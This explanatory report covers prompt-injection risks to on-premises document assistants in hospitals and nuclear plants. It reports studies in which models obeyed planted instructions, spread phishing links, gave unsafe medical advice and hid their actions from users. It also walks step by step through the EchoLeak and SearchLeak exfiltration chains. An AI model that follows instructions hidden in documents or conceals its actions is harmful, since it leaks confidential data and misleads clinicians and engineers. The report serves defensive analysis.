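# Security of specialised language-model assistants inside hospitals, nuclear plants and other safety-critical institutions

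## How these assistants are built and who could attack them

A specialised language-model assistant is a system that answers employees' questions in ordinary language, using an institution's own documents. Its core is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. The assistant also includes a search engine for the institution's files, a log-in, a set of permissions, a chat window and sometimes tools that let the model do things such as run calculations or save files. Many of its security problems come from how these parts interact.

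Since about 2024, hospitals and nuclear operators have been installing these assistants to work with records they would never put on the open internet. Many run them on-premises, meaning on servers that the institution controls and that staff can usually reach only from its internal network. This avoids having a cloud company hold patient files or plant drawings, but several other risks remain. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the assistant will later read, get it to reveal text they have no right to see, corrupt the documents or training data so that its answers are wrong, or copy the model.

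### Assistants in nuclear plants and hospitals

Diablo Canyon is California's only remaining nuclear power plant. In November 2024 its operator, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a document-search assistant from the start-up Atomic Canyon. According to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*, the companies presented it as the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The software turns scanned pages into searchable text. It then uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question.

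PG&E put eight Nvidia H100 processors in the plant and kept the software off the cloud so that internal documents would stay on site, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*. The first users could search only public regulatory papers, but PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025. Staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records, according to Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president. Nuclear Engineering International puts the archive at more than two billion pages.

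On 18 August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies opened a second product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to the US nuclear fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) lists the partners as the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). NIVA answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and a separate half of the product searches operating experience, the industry's record of what has happened at its plants. Constellation, which runs 21 reactors, was among the early users in a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

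NIVA runs on the same Neutron platform. Both products find passages with FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained on 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Atomic Canyon has published FERMI, so anyone can download and study the models that select passages for nuclear staff.

The two products pose quite different security problems. Neutron sits inside one plant, alongside that plant's procedures and maintenance history, while NIVA is a shared service for many companies. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides for a regulator's symposium, shows a landing page behind an INPO log-in and a design in which the partner organisations keep control of their own data and infrastructure.

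For *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications*, Sütfeld and Thore (2025), of the Swedish institute RISE, held three workshops and interviewed nine employees of the four companies that run nuclear plants in Sweden and Finland. They asked what the operators wanted and what their rules allowed, at a time when the operators were still working out their requirements. Every operator required servers to be on company premises, either at the plant or in an office building, and staff computers to reach them over the company's own intranet. Some sites required plant data to stay on site, while at others another building of the same company would probably be acceptable.

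One operator stored around 4 million documents, some of them hundreds of pages long. Another had about 650,000, plus 210,000 digital drawings. Nearly every use the operators had in mind needed classified material, and they wanted employees without clearance for a document never to see any of its content, except possibly its title. Sütfeld and Thore thought it reasonable to extend the hosting rules to trained models, since a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) may hold training data.

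This study of needs drew on only nine interviews, so its evidence is limited. The most advanced local trial it found used a small model that could handle only a few documents at a time. The hosting rules are the most useful part of the study because they show why a nuclear operator cannot simply buy a cloud subscription.

Hospitals have gone further in putting these assistants into daily use. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant they built into the patient-record system of Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. It runs Qwen3-235B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one $400,000 server. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people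 used it for 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information in a patient's record or to summarise the record.

### Office work and control systems

None of these assistants moves a control rod or sets an infusion pump. Sütfeld and Thore agreed with the operators to leave safety-critical uses out of their project. Zawalick told The Markup that Neutron was not a "decision-maker", and Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now".

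An attacker who takes over a control system can open a valve directly, while one who takes over a document assistant can only mislead the person who opens it or steal what the assistant reads. Having a person between the assistant and the equipment is a safeguard, though a weaker one once staff stop checking the assistant's answers.

The line between office work and plant operation is also shifting. The next part of NIVA is a troubleshooting assistant that will suggest likely causes of equipment faults, with citations that engineers are supposed to check against plant records before acting. Executives from Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that such software could eventually play a more direct part in building and operating plants. *Practical Application of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Power Generation Industry*, a thesis on Canadian-designed reactors, describes a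 language model that scores plant condition records for safety events. This scoring is office work, but a wrong score could mean that nobody looks at a real problem.

The label "office work" describes what the software is connected to and is a poor guide to how much a wrong answer matters. At Saint-Luc, 11% of the hospital-wide conversations concerned clinical decisions, and the hospital notified the assistant to the Belgian regulator as an in-house medical device.

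### One question, from log-in to answer

Suppose a nuclear plant runs an assistant that searches one million procedures, maintenance logs, incident reports, manuals and contractors' reports. Together, these documents form its retrieval corpus. Software has split them into ten million passages, an average of ten per document. All staff may read 900,000 of the documents. Another 90,000 require engineering clearance, and only a few dozen people may read the remaining 10,000, which cover physical security.

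The plant downloaded a base model, a general language model whose developer had published the weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 20,000 of the plant's incident reports. The server has no internet connection, but new contractors' reports enter the corpus every night. The assistant can also draft work orders and send internal email.

A maintenance engineer wants to know why the seal on a feedwater pump failed last winter.

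**Log-in and permissions.** When the engineer signs in, the assistant looks up what that person may read. At Saint-Luc, the patient-record system handles this step by issuing a digital token limited by the clinician's role, the selected patient and the application's permissions, so the assistant can fetch only what the clinician could already open. In the invented plant, the engineer has engineering clearance but no security clearance, so the search leaves out the 10,000 security documents and covers 9.9 million passages.

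**Embedding.** A second, smaller model converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same for each passage when its document was added to the corpus. Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) lists computing embeddings among Neutron's functions.

**Ranking.** The search engine compares the question's embedding q with each passage's embedding d. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

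cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / ( √(Σ qᵢ²) × √(Σ dᵢ²) )

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by it keeps a passage from scoring higher just because its numbers are large. Scores run from −1 to 1. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the question is (1, 2, 2) and a passage about pump seals is (2, 1, 2), the top is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, each list has length 3, and the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. A passage about the canteen at (2, −2, 1) scores 0.

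This score measures how close a passage's subject is to that of the query, so a forged passage about pump seals can score as well as a genuine one, and a secret passage as well as a public one. Other parts of the system have to check whether a passage is true, who wrote it and whether the user is cleared to read it.

**Context and answer.** The assistant combines the best few passages (eight in the invented plant) with the question and the operator's standing instructions. The result is the context, which is all the text the model reads for one answer. The model then writes its reply, ideally citing each document it used.

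**Tool call.** If the engineer also asks for a work order, the model, which can only produce text, writes a short structured request in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software then carries out the request, normally with the permissions of whoever logged in.

Real systems depart from this pattern. For patient records, Saint-Luc skips the similarity search and takes up to 20 documents from the patient's file, to a limit of 50,000 characters, then adds up to ten recent documents from other care providers. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan removed embeddings altogether. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model there uses tools to search a tree of folders by keyword, open files and run code, repeating these steps until it has the necessary information.

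On 180 questions that the development team wrote, the model scored 97.2% when it could choose what to do next, against 81.3% when it received the results of a single keyword search. Almost all the gain came on questions that required filtering or counting across many documents. However, a model with that much freedom can also do more damage if an attacker controls it.

### Why the model can mistake a document for an order

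A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It writes its output one token at a time, basing each on everything before it. The operator's instructions, the engineer's question and a paragraph from a contractor's report all arrive in that same sequence, with no separate channel for commands.

Ordinary software usually keeps instructions separate from data. A well-built database query holds the command and the customer's name in separate slots, so a name that happens to contain a command is still treated as a name. Developers of language models try to imitate this by putting markers around each part of the context and training the model to give the operator's instructions priority over text in a document. But the markers are tokens like any others, and the model has only learned the priority from examples, with nothing to enforce it.

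Developers also can't simply train the model to ignore instructions in documents. Sütfeld and Thore describe how a model can learn a task from a few worked examples placed in its context, with no change to its weights. RAG depends on the same responsiveness to text in the context. A plant procedure consists largely of instructions, and the engineer may well want the model to apply them. The model must use wording and position alone to work out whose instructions to follow. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone plants instructions in a document, email or record and the model wrongly follows them.

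### The attackers, by what they can reach

*An outsider whose document the assistant reads* needs no account or password. Physicians need a patient's whole history, so Saint-Luc's assistant reads discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from other providers, which arrive through the Brussels health network. People who do not work for the hospital therefore write part of what its model reads. In the invented plant, the nightly batch of contractors' reports gives outsiders the same opening. This attacker cannot see the assistant's answers directly, so any gain depends on what the assistant does after reading the document, or on what a member of staff does after believing the assistant.

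*An employee with limited clearance* has a valid account and can put questions to the assistant. The Nordic operators had this person in mind when they asked for a rule on classified content. The employee needs no technical skill, and the motive may be only curiosity about a neighbour's medical file. The number of accounts also matters. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a service open to more than 10,000 employees of University Hospital Bonn, and somebody in a workforce that large will try to get information they are not cleared to see.

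*A supplier of models or data* could compromise an assistant before it starts running. None of the three hospitals trained its own base model. Saint-Luc downloaded Qwen3, Bonn used DeepSeek-R1 in its pilot, and Hokkaido runs Kimi K2.6, whose weights fill 595 gigabytes. Nobody can read through that many numbers and predict how the model will behave in every case. The hospitals also rely on ordinary software from outside. All three built their chat window on the open-source project Open WebUI, so a compromise of that project could reach all of them. The hospitals therefore take a lot on trust, though none of this is evidence that any supplier has tampered with anything.

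*An intruder on the network* may have got in with a stolen password or through an infected laptop. With enough access, this person can copy the weights, edit documents in the corpus or read the logs without having to trick the model. The logs are a new target. Nowak and colleagues point out that chat histories, questions and server logs become sensitive records themselves. Bonn's data protection officer required that chats be kept for no more than 30 days.

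### What an isolated network stops

An isolated network completely stops a stranger on the internet from connecting to the assistant directly, but that stranger is not among those four attackers. It does not completely stop any of the four, and it helps more against some than others.

Isolating the server from the internet does not keep out the outsider's document, because the institution brings it in itself. It does prevent planted instructions from making the assistant send confidential data directly to an outside address, which security specialists call exfiltration, and this is a large benefit. Isolation makes no difference to the employee, who is already inside. Malicious code from a supplier can no longer contact whoever planted it, but a model that someone has trained to give bad answers gives them just as well offline. The intruder finds it harder to get in and to get data out, but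 isolation does little to limit what they can do once inside.

The Bonn team built its service around isolation. The chat and model software run on an internal network with no route to the outside, firewall rules on the host machine block other connections, and a monitor shuts the software down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. The system passed all of its automated tests, and the monitor found no breach during a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists. The tests that Nowak and colleagues list cover connections, firewall rules and encryption, so they are good evidence that the isolation works but don't show what the model does with a hostile document inside the network. The team also warns that local hosting alone does not rule out leaks through software flaws, misconfiguration or a compromised supplier.

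These assistants are seldom fully isolated. Saint-Luc keeps patient data inside the hospital, but its assistant searches administrative documents through a secured gateway to a private cloud. NIVA serves many companies through a shared log-in, so no single plant's network contains it.

Hokkaido's assistant has run on the hospital's closed network since 14 September 2026. Its code-execution environment can communicate only through a few approved interfaces, and neither users nor the model can alter the hospital's reference documents. Enda and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still follow instructions planted in an attachment. They write that the unintended changes could then reach only the user's own conversation and workspace, and any shared folder the user can write to. Permissions set that limit, so it would be the same on an open network.

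## Instructions hidden in documents the assistant reads

A planted instruction causes harm only if four things happen. It must enter the retrieval corpus or some other place the assistant reads, the search engine must retrieve it when somebody asks a question, and the model must follow it. The result must also be something the attacker wanted, such as a wrong answer that a nurse acts on or an email sent outside the institution.

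The chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of these four steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened:

P(success) = P(enters) × P(retrieved, once entered) × P(obeyed, once retrieved) × P(effect, once obeyed)

Suppose, using made-up numbers for the invented plant, that a hostile contractor's report has a 90% chance of getting into the nightly batch. The search engine returns the hostile passage for 20% of questions on its subject, the model follows the passage's instructions 5% of the times it reads them, and half of those cases lead to something the attacker wanted. The chance that any one question on that subject leads to such an outcome is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0045, or 0.45%.

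A researcher who pastes the same passage directly into the model's context and counts how often the model obeys will report 5%, eleven times as high. Both figures would be correct. Most published tests start with the hostile text already in the context, so their results don't measure the chance that an attack on a real institution succeeds.

### From a demonstration to real phishing emails

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user leaves text where the model will later read it. Until early 2023, researchers who worked on prompt injection had mostly pictured a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. Even text on the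 page that the user couldn't see could steer the chatbot.

They also listed ways for hostile text to get in, including web pages, emails that an assistant processes automatically, and text that a user copies and pastes without reading. Their list covers offline models that search a private collection of files, the arrangement hospitals and nuclear operators now use. The evidence was a set of demonstrations, which established that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

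Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, showed the same weakness with a harmless example. He gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed something peculiar about the document and solved the extra problem anyway.

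The text an assistant extracts from a PDF can differ from what an employee sees on opening it. Having someone review incoming reports before they enter the corpus will catch some hostile text, but not text that only the software extracts.

Attackers now use hidden instructions against real targets. In October 2026, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Security researchers had already shown with EchoLeak that a single email could extract data from a workplace assistant.

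### Getting past the search engine

A text planted in a corpus of a million documents must compete with many others to be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier researchers mostly avoided this problem. In some tests, for example, the user asks the assistant to deal with the "latest email", which is the hostile one.

Chang's team measured how often the retrieval step returned a planted hostile text. They took 11 public document collections that researchers use to compare search engines. The collections ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and covered subjects including medicine, finance and science. For each collection, the team drew 100 natural questions and planted one hostile text per question. They counted a text as retrieved if it appeared among the top five results.

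Ordinary planted text never reached the top five in any of the 11 collections. Planted text that the team had tuned to rank highly reached it almost every time in seven collections, and typically more than 80% of the time in harder ones.

The zero offers limited reassurance, because the ordinary text was a bare instruction unrelated to the question and so had no relevant content to make it rank highly. A paragraph about pump seals that also contains an instruction would be more likely to rank highly when an engineer asks about pump seals, because most of its words are on the subject. The result does show that an attacker can't put a generic instruction anywhere in a large corpus and expect the assistant to find it.

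Large collections were as vulnerable to the tuned text as small ones, and none of the eight embedding models tested resisted it, including some large commercial ones. A collection was better protected when it held many genuine documents close to the question, because the planted text had to outrank all of them. A plant with forty reports on the same pump is safer in this respect than one with two.

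The attacker also needs to know or correctly guess which embedding model the institution uses. In tests, text tuned for one model often worked poorly with an unrelated one, and in one pairing it reached the top five results only 10% of the time. An institution that uses a well-known public model can't rely on this for protection.

Chang and colleagues tested only searches that rank passages by their embeddings. They acknowledge that adding a keyword search or using a second model to reorder the results might each weaken the attack. Their results also do not cover the assistants at Hokkaido and Saint-Luc, which do not use embeddings. Saint-Luc's assistant reads recent outside letters directly, so such a letter has a good chance of reaching the model whatever its wording.

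### Retrieved text does not always work

Chang's team then tested what happens after retrieval. They used emails from Enron, the collapsed US energy company, and gave an assistant ten questions that an employee might ask, with one hostile email planted for each. The tuned emails reached the top five retrieved results in 98% to 100% of trials. The assistant's behaviour then depended heavily on the instructions in the email.

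With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the assistant sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of trials, but ran a hostile program in only 2% to 4%. When the team split the same work among several cooperating AI agents, the hostile program ran in 72% to 80% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the program treated it as safe because it came from another agent in the group, and did not have access to the email behind it. Retrieval almost always succeeded in both setups, so nearly all of the difference came from the later steps.

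They also checked how well the usual shortcut, pasting the hostile text directly into the context, predicts the result of the whole chain. With several agents and GPT-4o, the shortcut underestimated the result for the hostile program, giving 58% when the full test gave up to 80%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it overestimated the result for an email that spreads copies of its own instructions, giving 83% when the full test gave between 46% and 64%.

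The team also tested simple question-answering assistants, using 11 open-weight models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, and a planted text that dictated the answer. When the search returned that text, most of the models gave the dictated answer nearly every time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models trained to follow instructions, the training that makes them useful as assistants, were generally more vulnerable than those without it.

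### The public competition

The largest of these tests of whether models obey hidden instructions was a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with help from several large developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models.

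Each of the 41 scenarios put a model partway through a legitimate task, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages. Participants could insert text into one item the model read, such as a marketing email. They could see the whole conversation and knew which harmful action they were trying to make the model take. Their text went straight into the model's context, so they didn't need a search engine to return it.

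In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its result.

These percentages depend on which attempts are counted. Participants could try a text, look at the response, and drop it without submitting it for judgement. The 8,648 successes make up 3.2% of all attempts, including the dropped ones, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted.

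Afterwards the organisers reran 2,679 of the winning texts on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every text in the set had already worked on at least one model.

The rerun matters more to a hospital than the headline range does. Saint-Luc, Bonn and Hokkaido built their assistants on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models. Their versions differ from those in the competition, but attacks there succeeded notably less often against Claude and GPT models than against any other family. An institution that insists on running its assistant on its own servers can't switch to Claude or a flagship GPT model, because their developers don't publish the weights.

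The competition's models are also about a year old. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes pre-release tests, Anthropic reported the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but found the model broadly comparable to its predecessors on attacks of this general kind. Anthropic has since introduced version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

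Results on Gray Swan's benchmark suggest some improvement. However, the benchmark ranks models, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how often its own assistant would obey malicious instructions hidden in a discharge letter.

### The same model, different ways in

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) studied how much an attack's route into the assistant matters. They set up OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use email, chat, files and the web, on a real server with test accounts and a small amount of real cryptocurrency. They ran 169 attack cases on each of five models. The attacker's goals included stealing a summary of the inbox and switching off the server's firewall.

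Overall success ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, but the totals hide very different results for each entry point:

| Entry point (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Document on the server (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Link to a code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
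| Public web post (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Every group-chat attack worked, and Zhao and colleagues found a cause in the software surrounding the model. OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, while it labelled emails and files as tool output. The attacks worked even from an account that was not allowed to message the assistant privately, and none of the five models made up for the wrong label.

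For an institution with an on-premises assistant, the row for documents on the server is probably the closest match, and the results there differed greatly between models. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, obeyed the instructions in half the planted documents, while Opus 4.6 obeyed none of those in the documents. GLM-5 obeyed only 6% of the planted emails, so a test that used only email would have made it look fairly safe.

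The 50 document cases come from ten templates, each used for five goals, so they are less varied than 50 separate attacks. The four repository cases are too few for a useful percentage. Zhao and colleagues also had the agent open the hostile file as part of its task, so their results again don't account for the chance that a search would find it. Their figures are best used to compare entry points and models within this setup.

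### Two medical tests

A simulated medical consultation produced a far higher rate than any in the competition. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025, in the medical journal JAMA Network Open) tested whether hidden text could make a chatbot recommend an unsafe treatment to a patient.

The study used 12 scenarios. In one, a pregnant patient had nausea and the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. Each scenario ran on three models, three times with hidden text and three times without it on each model, for a total of 216 dialogues. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with hidden text (94.4%) and in four of the 108 controls without it.

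The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small and inexpensive. The first two gave the unsafe advice in every dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three dialogues that tested it. Five of the 12 scenarios promoted red ginseng, which is unsafe for a patient with intestinal bleeding but much less dangerous than thalidomide. Those five account for 45 of the 102 successful attacks. Without them, the success rate is 57 of 63, or about 90%.

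In this study, software added the hidden text to the patient's own message before the model received it, as a malicious browser extension might, rather than placing it in a document. Some of the added text consisted of invented medical studies and guidelines, which makes the test similar to a different attack, in which a false document contains no instructions.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models of 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the dangerous advice in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. These results show that stronger models could fail too, but five runs per model are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. A model that fails 55% of the time would still fail all five runs in about one test in 20.

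In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that read medical images report a healthy organ when the image showed a tumour. They used images from 18 cancer patients, including scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides, all showing a tumour that a laboratory had confirmed. They put instructions in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. Some of the writing in the images was so faint or small that a person would easily miss it.

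The four models tested, all from 2024, missed between 17% and 41% of the tumours even without an attack, so the researchers measured success as the rise in the share of tumours missed. Across 594 attacks, that rise ranged from 33 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus to 67 for GPT-4o, which missed 22% without an attack and 89% with one.

Hospitals routinely receive images from outside radiologists, on a disc or through a server, so this attack could plausibly reach them that way. But in the study, general-purpose models received only a single image and a short request to describe it. No hospital in the study relied on the answers, and a radiologist looking at the same image might have seen the tumour.

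### Why 94% and 0.5% can both be right

The gap between the medical studies and the competition arises partly because the medical studies mostly used older models, and the main JAMA test used small ones. This can't explain the whole gap, because the competition also included Lee's flagship models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They failed in at least four out of five of Lee's runs, but Sonnet's failure rate in the competition was 1.0%.

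The attacker's access differed too. In Lee's study the hostile text arrived inside the user's message, where a model normally receives the instructions it should follow. In the competition it arrived inside an email, a file or a web page. Results from LivePI's group chats suggest that this difference matters a great deal, because every attack succeeded there once the software had presented a stranger's words as the user's. A hospital should therefore be cautious about applying the 94% figure to instructions in a discharge letter, which its assistant should present to the model as a document.

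The studies also defined success differently. Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation. Most competition scenarios required the model to take a specific action and leave no trace of it in its answer, which is harder to achieve. The medical researchers also reused finished attack texts, while the competition counted every attempt, including beginners' rough drafts. The competition's rerun of winning texts, with success rates from 2.5% to 53%, is a fairer comparison with the medical studies than the 0.5% figure.

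None of these figures gives the probability that an attack on a particular hospital will work. The competition's organisers describe their rates as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, because their participants knew so much about the target. That is reasonable for the average participant, but a skilled attacker with one good text might exceed those rates.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

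A 0.5% success rate sounds safe until somebody tries many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that one attempt fails is (1 − p), and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail. For p = 0.005 and n = 200, this is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the competition's highest rate, 8.5%, eight attempts give the attacker just over a 50% chance.

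Attempts are independent if the result of one has no bearing on the next, which is rarely true of real attempts. If one of 200 hostile texts always works on a certain assistant and the other 199 never do, the average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 200 times has a 0.5% chance of success, while one who sends each text once is certain to succeed. The formula's 63% lies between the two, and a hospital can't tell from the average rate alone which kind of attacker it faces.

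Anthropic's own tests found that repeating an attack made it much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat, citing a system card that Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, reports that in one setting a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt the figure had risen to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the figure would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and come very close to 100% long before the 200th. Some attacks therefore evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them.

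Participants in the competition learned as they went, because they saw each response immediately and could reuse on one model what had worked on another. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and one family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When the organisers reran winning texts on the Claude and GPT models where they had originally succeeded, the texts worked at least half the time. The relevant success rate for an attacker who already has such a text is therefore closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

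An outsider who sends a letter to a hospital lacks this feedback because they can't see the assistant's reply. If the letter fails, they may never learn whether the search engine didn't retrieve it or the model didn't follow its instructions. They could still practise on a private copy, since anyone can download the open-weight models these hospitals use. The copy won't reproduce the hospital's documents, permissions or standing instructions, but it lets an attacker discard the weakest texts before sending anything.

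The number of attempts can also grow without further work by the attacker. Each question that retrieves the hostile document is another attempt, and a report on a common fault might be retrieved hundreds of times. These attempts are far from independent, because the hostile text stays the same and only the question and the surrounding passages change. Each attempt also gives staff a chance to notice an odd answer, and the attempts stop once somebody removes the document.

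## How injected instructions have carried data out of workplace assistants

An outsider who hides instructions in a document usually can't see the assistant's answer, so to steal data they need the assistant to copy confidential text somewhere they can read it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison gives three conditions for this kind of theft and calls them the "lethal trifecta": the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and has some way to send data out.

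Injected instructions can steal data only if the assistant has access to data worth stealing, reads text that an attacker can plant, and has a way to send data to the attacker. A chatbot on a public website reads strangers' text but may have nothing worth stealing. An assistant that reads only what trustworthy colleagues have written never receives the hostile instructions. If the assistant has no way to send data out, planted text can still cause a wrong answer, but the attacker gets no data.

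Willison writes that any system with all three will have the problem. Theft is possible in any such system, but how likely it is depends on whether the search engine retrieves the hostile text and whether the model follows it.

Hospitals and nuclear plants can hardly deny an assistant access to confidential documents, because they bought it to work with them. Keeping out text written by outsiders is nearly as hard when discharge letters and contractors' reports come from elsewhere. The remaining defence is to block the routes by which data can leave, but the best-documented attacks all used routes that the assistant's developer believed it had blocked.

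The attacks below all targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, a cloud assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions from an employee's emails and files. Security researchers carried out each attack to show that it worked.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, built the first of these attacks in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak* from the team's account. Without a log-in or any way to question Copilot, the attacker could only send an employee an ordinary-looking email and wait for the employee to ask Copilot something about work. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link.

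The theft relied on how browsers load images. When a chat window displays an image stored on another server, the browser requests it by its web address, which that server can log. The address can also contain data, so if the model has written a secret into it, whoever runs the server can read the secret.

Microsoft had several defences in place. One was a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which checked incoming content for injected instructions. The email read like normal business correspondence, and the classifier let it through.

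Copilot then placed the outsider's email in the same context as the company's documents, so the email's instructions could determine what the model did with those documents. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation".

The next barrier was a filter that removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed those written in a less common format. Finally, the browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request, so it passed the secret on to the attacker's server.

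The email's instructions also made Copilot leave the email out of the sources for its answer. The employee would have seen a broken image at most.

The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Copilot could draw on any email or file the employee was allowed to read. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, and the flaw was listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real victims.

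Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a product in use, though the theft was a demonstration on the live product and nobody is known to have lost anything. Willison found it less novel, having seen the same pattern in a dozen products. He thought it needed no new name, because models have never been able to take account of where text came from. A better reason to take EchoLeak seriously is that it worked without the user clicking anything, so training employees to be careful with links would not have helped.

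Willison describes how Aim Labs, in its EchoLeak attack, made the email touch on several subjects that employees commonly ask about. A search engine can apparently retrieve a hostile text just because it is relevant, without the tuning that Chang's team used.

### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that the security company Varonis found. The employee had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link carried text for the search box, and Copilot ran it immediately as though the employee had typed it, so the attacker did not need to place a hostile document in the company's files. The error resembles the one behind LivePI's group-chat results.

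Two further barriers then failed. Microsoft filtered the answer only once it was complete, and by then the browser had started to display it and had requested an image. The list of approved sites included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which relayed the request to an outside server much as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

An attacker could reach emails, calendar entries and any file the employee could open in the company's shared storage. Emails often contain one-time sign-in codes, and Taler warns that an attacker could use these to take over accounts, so the damage could continue after the single answer leaked.

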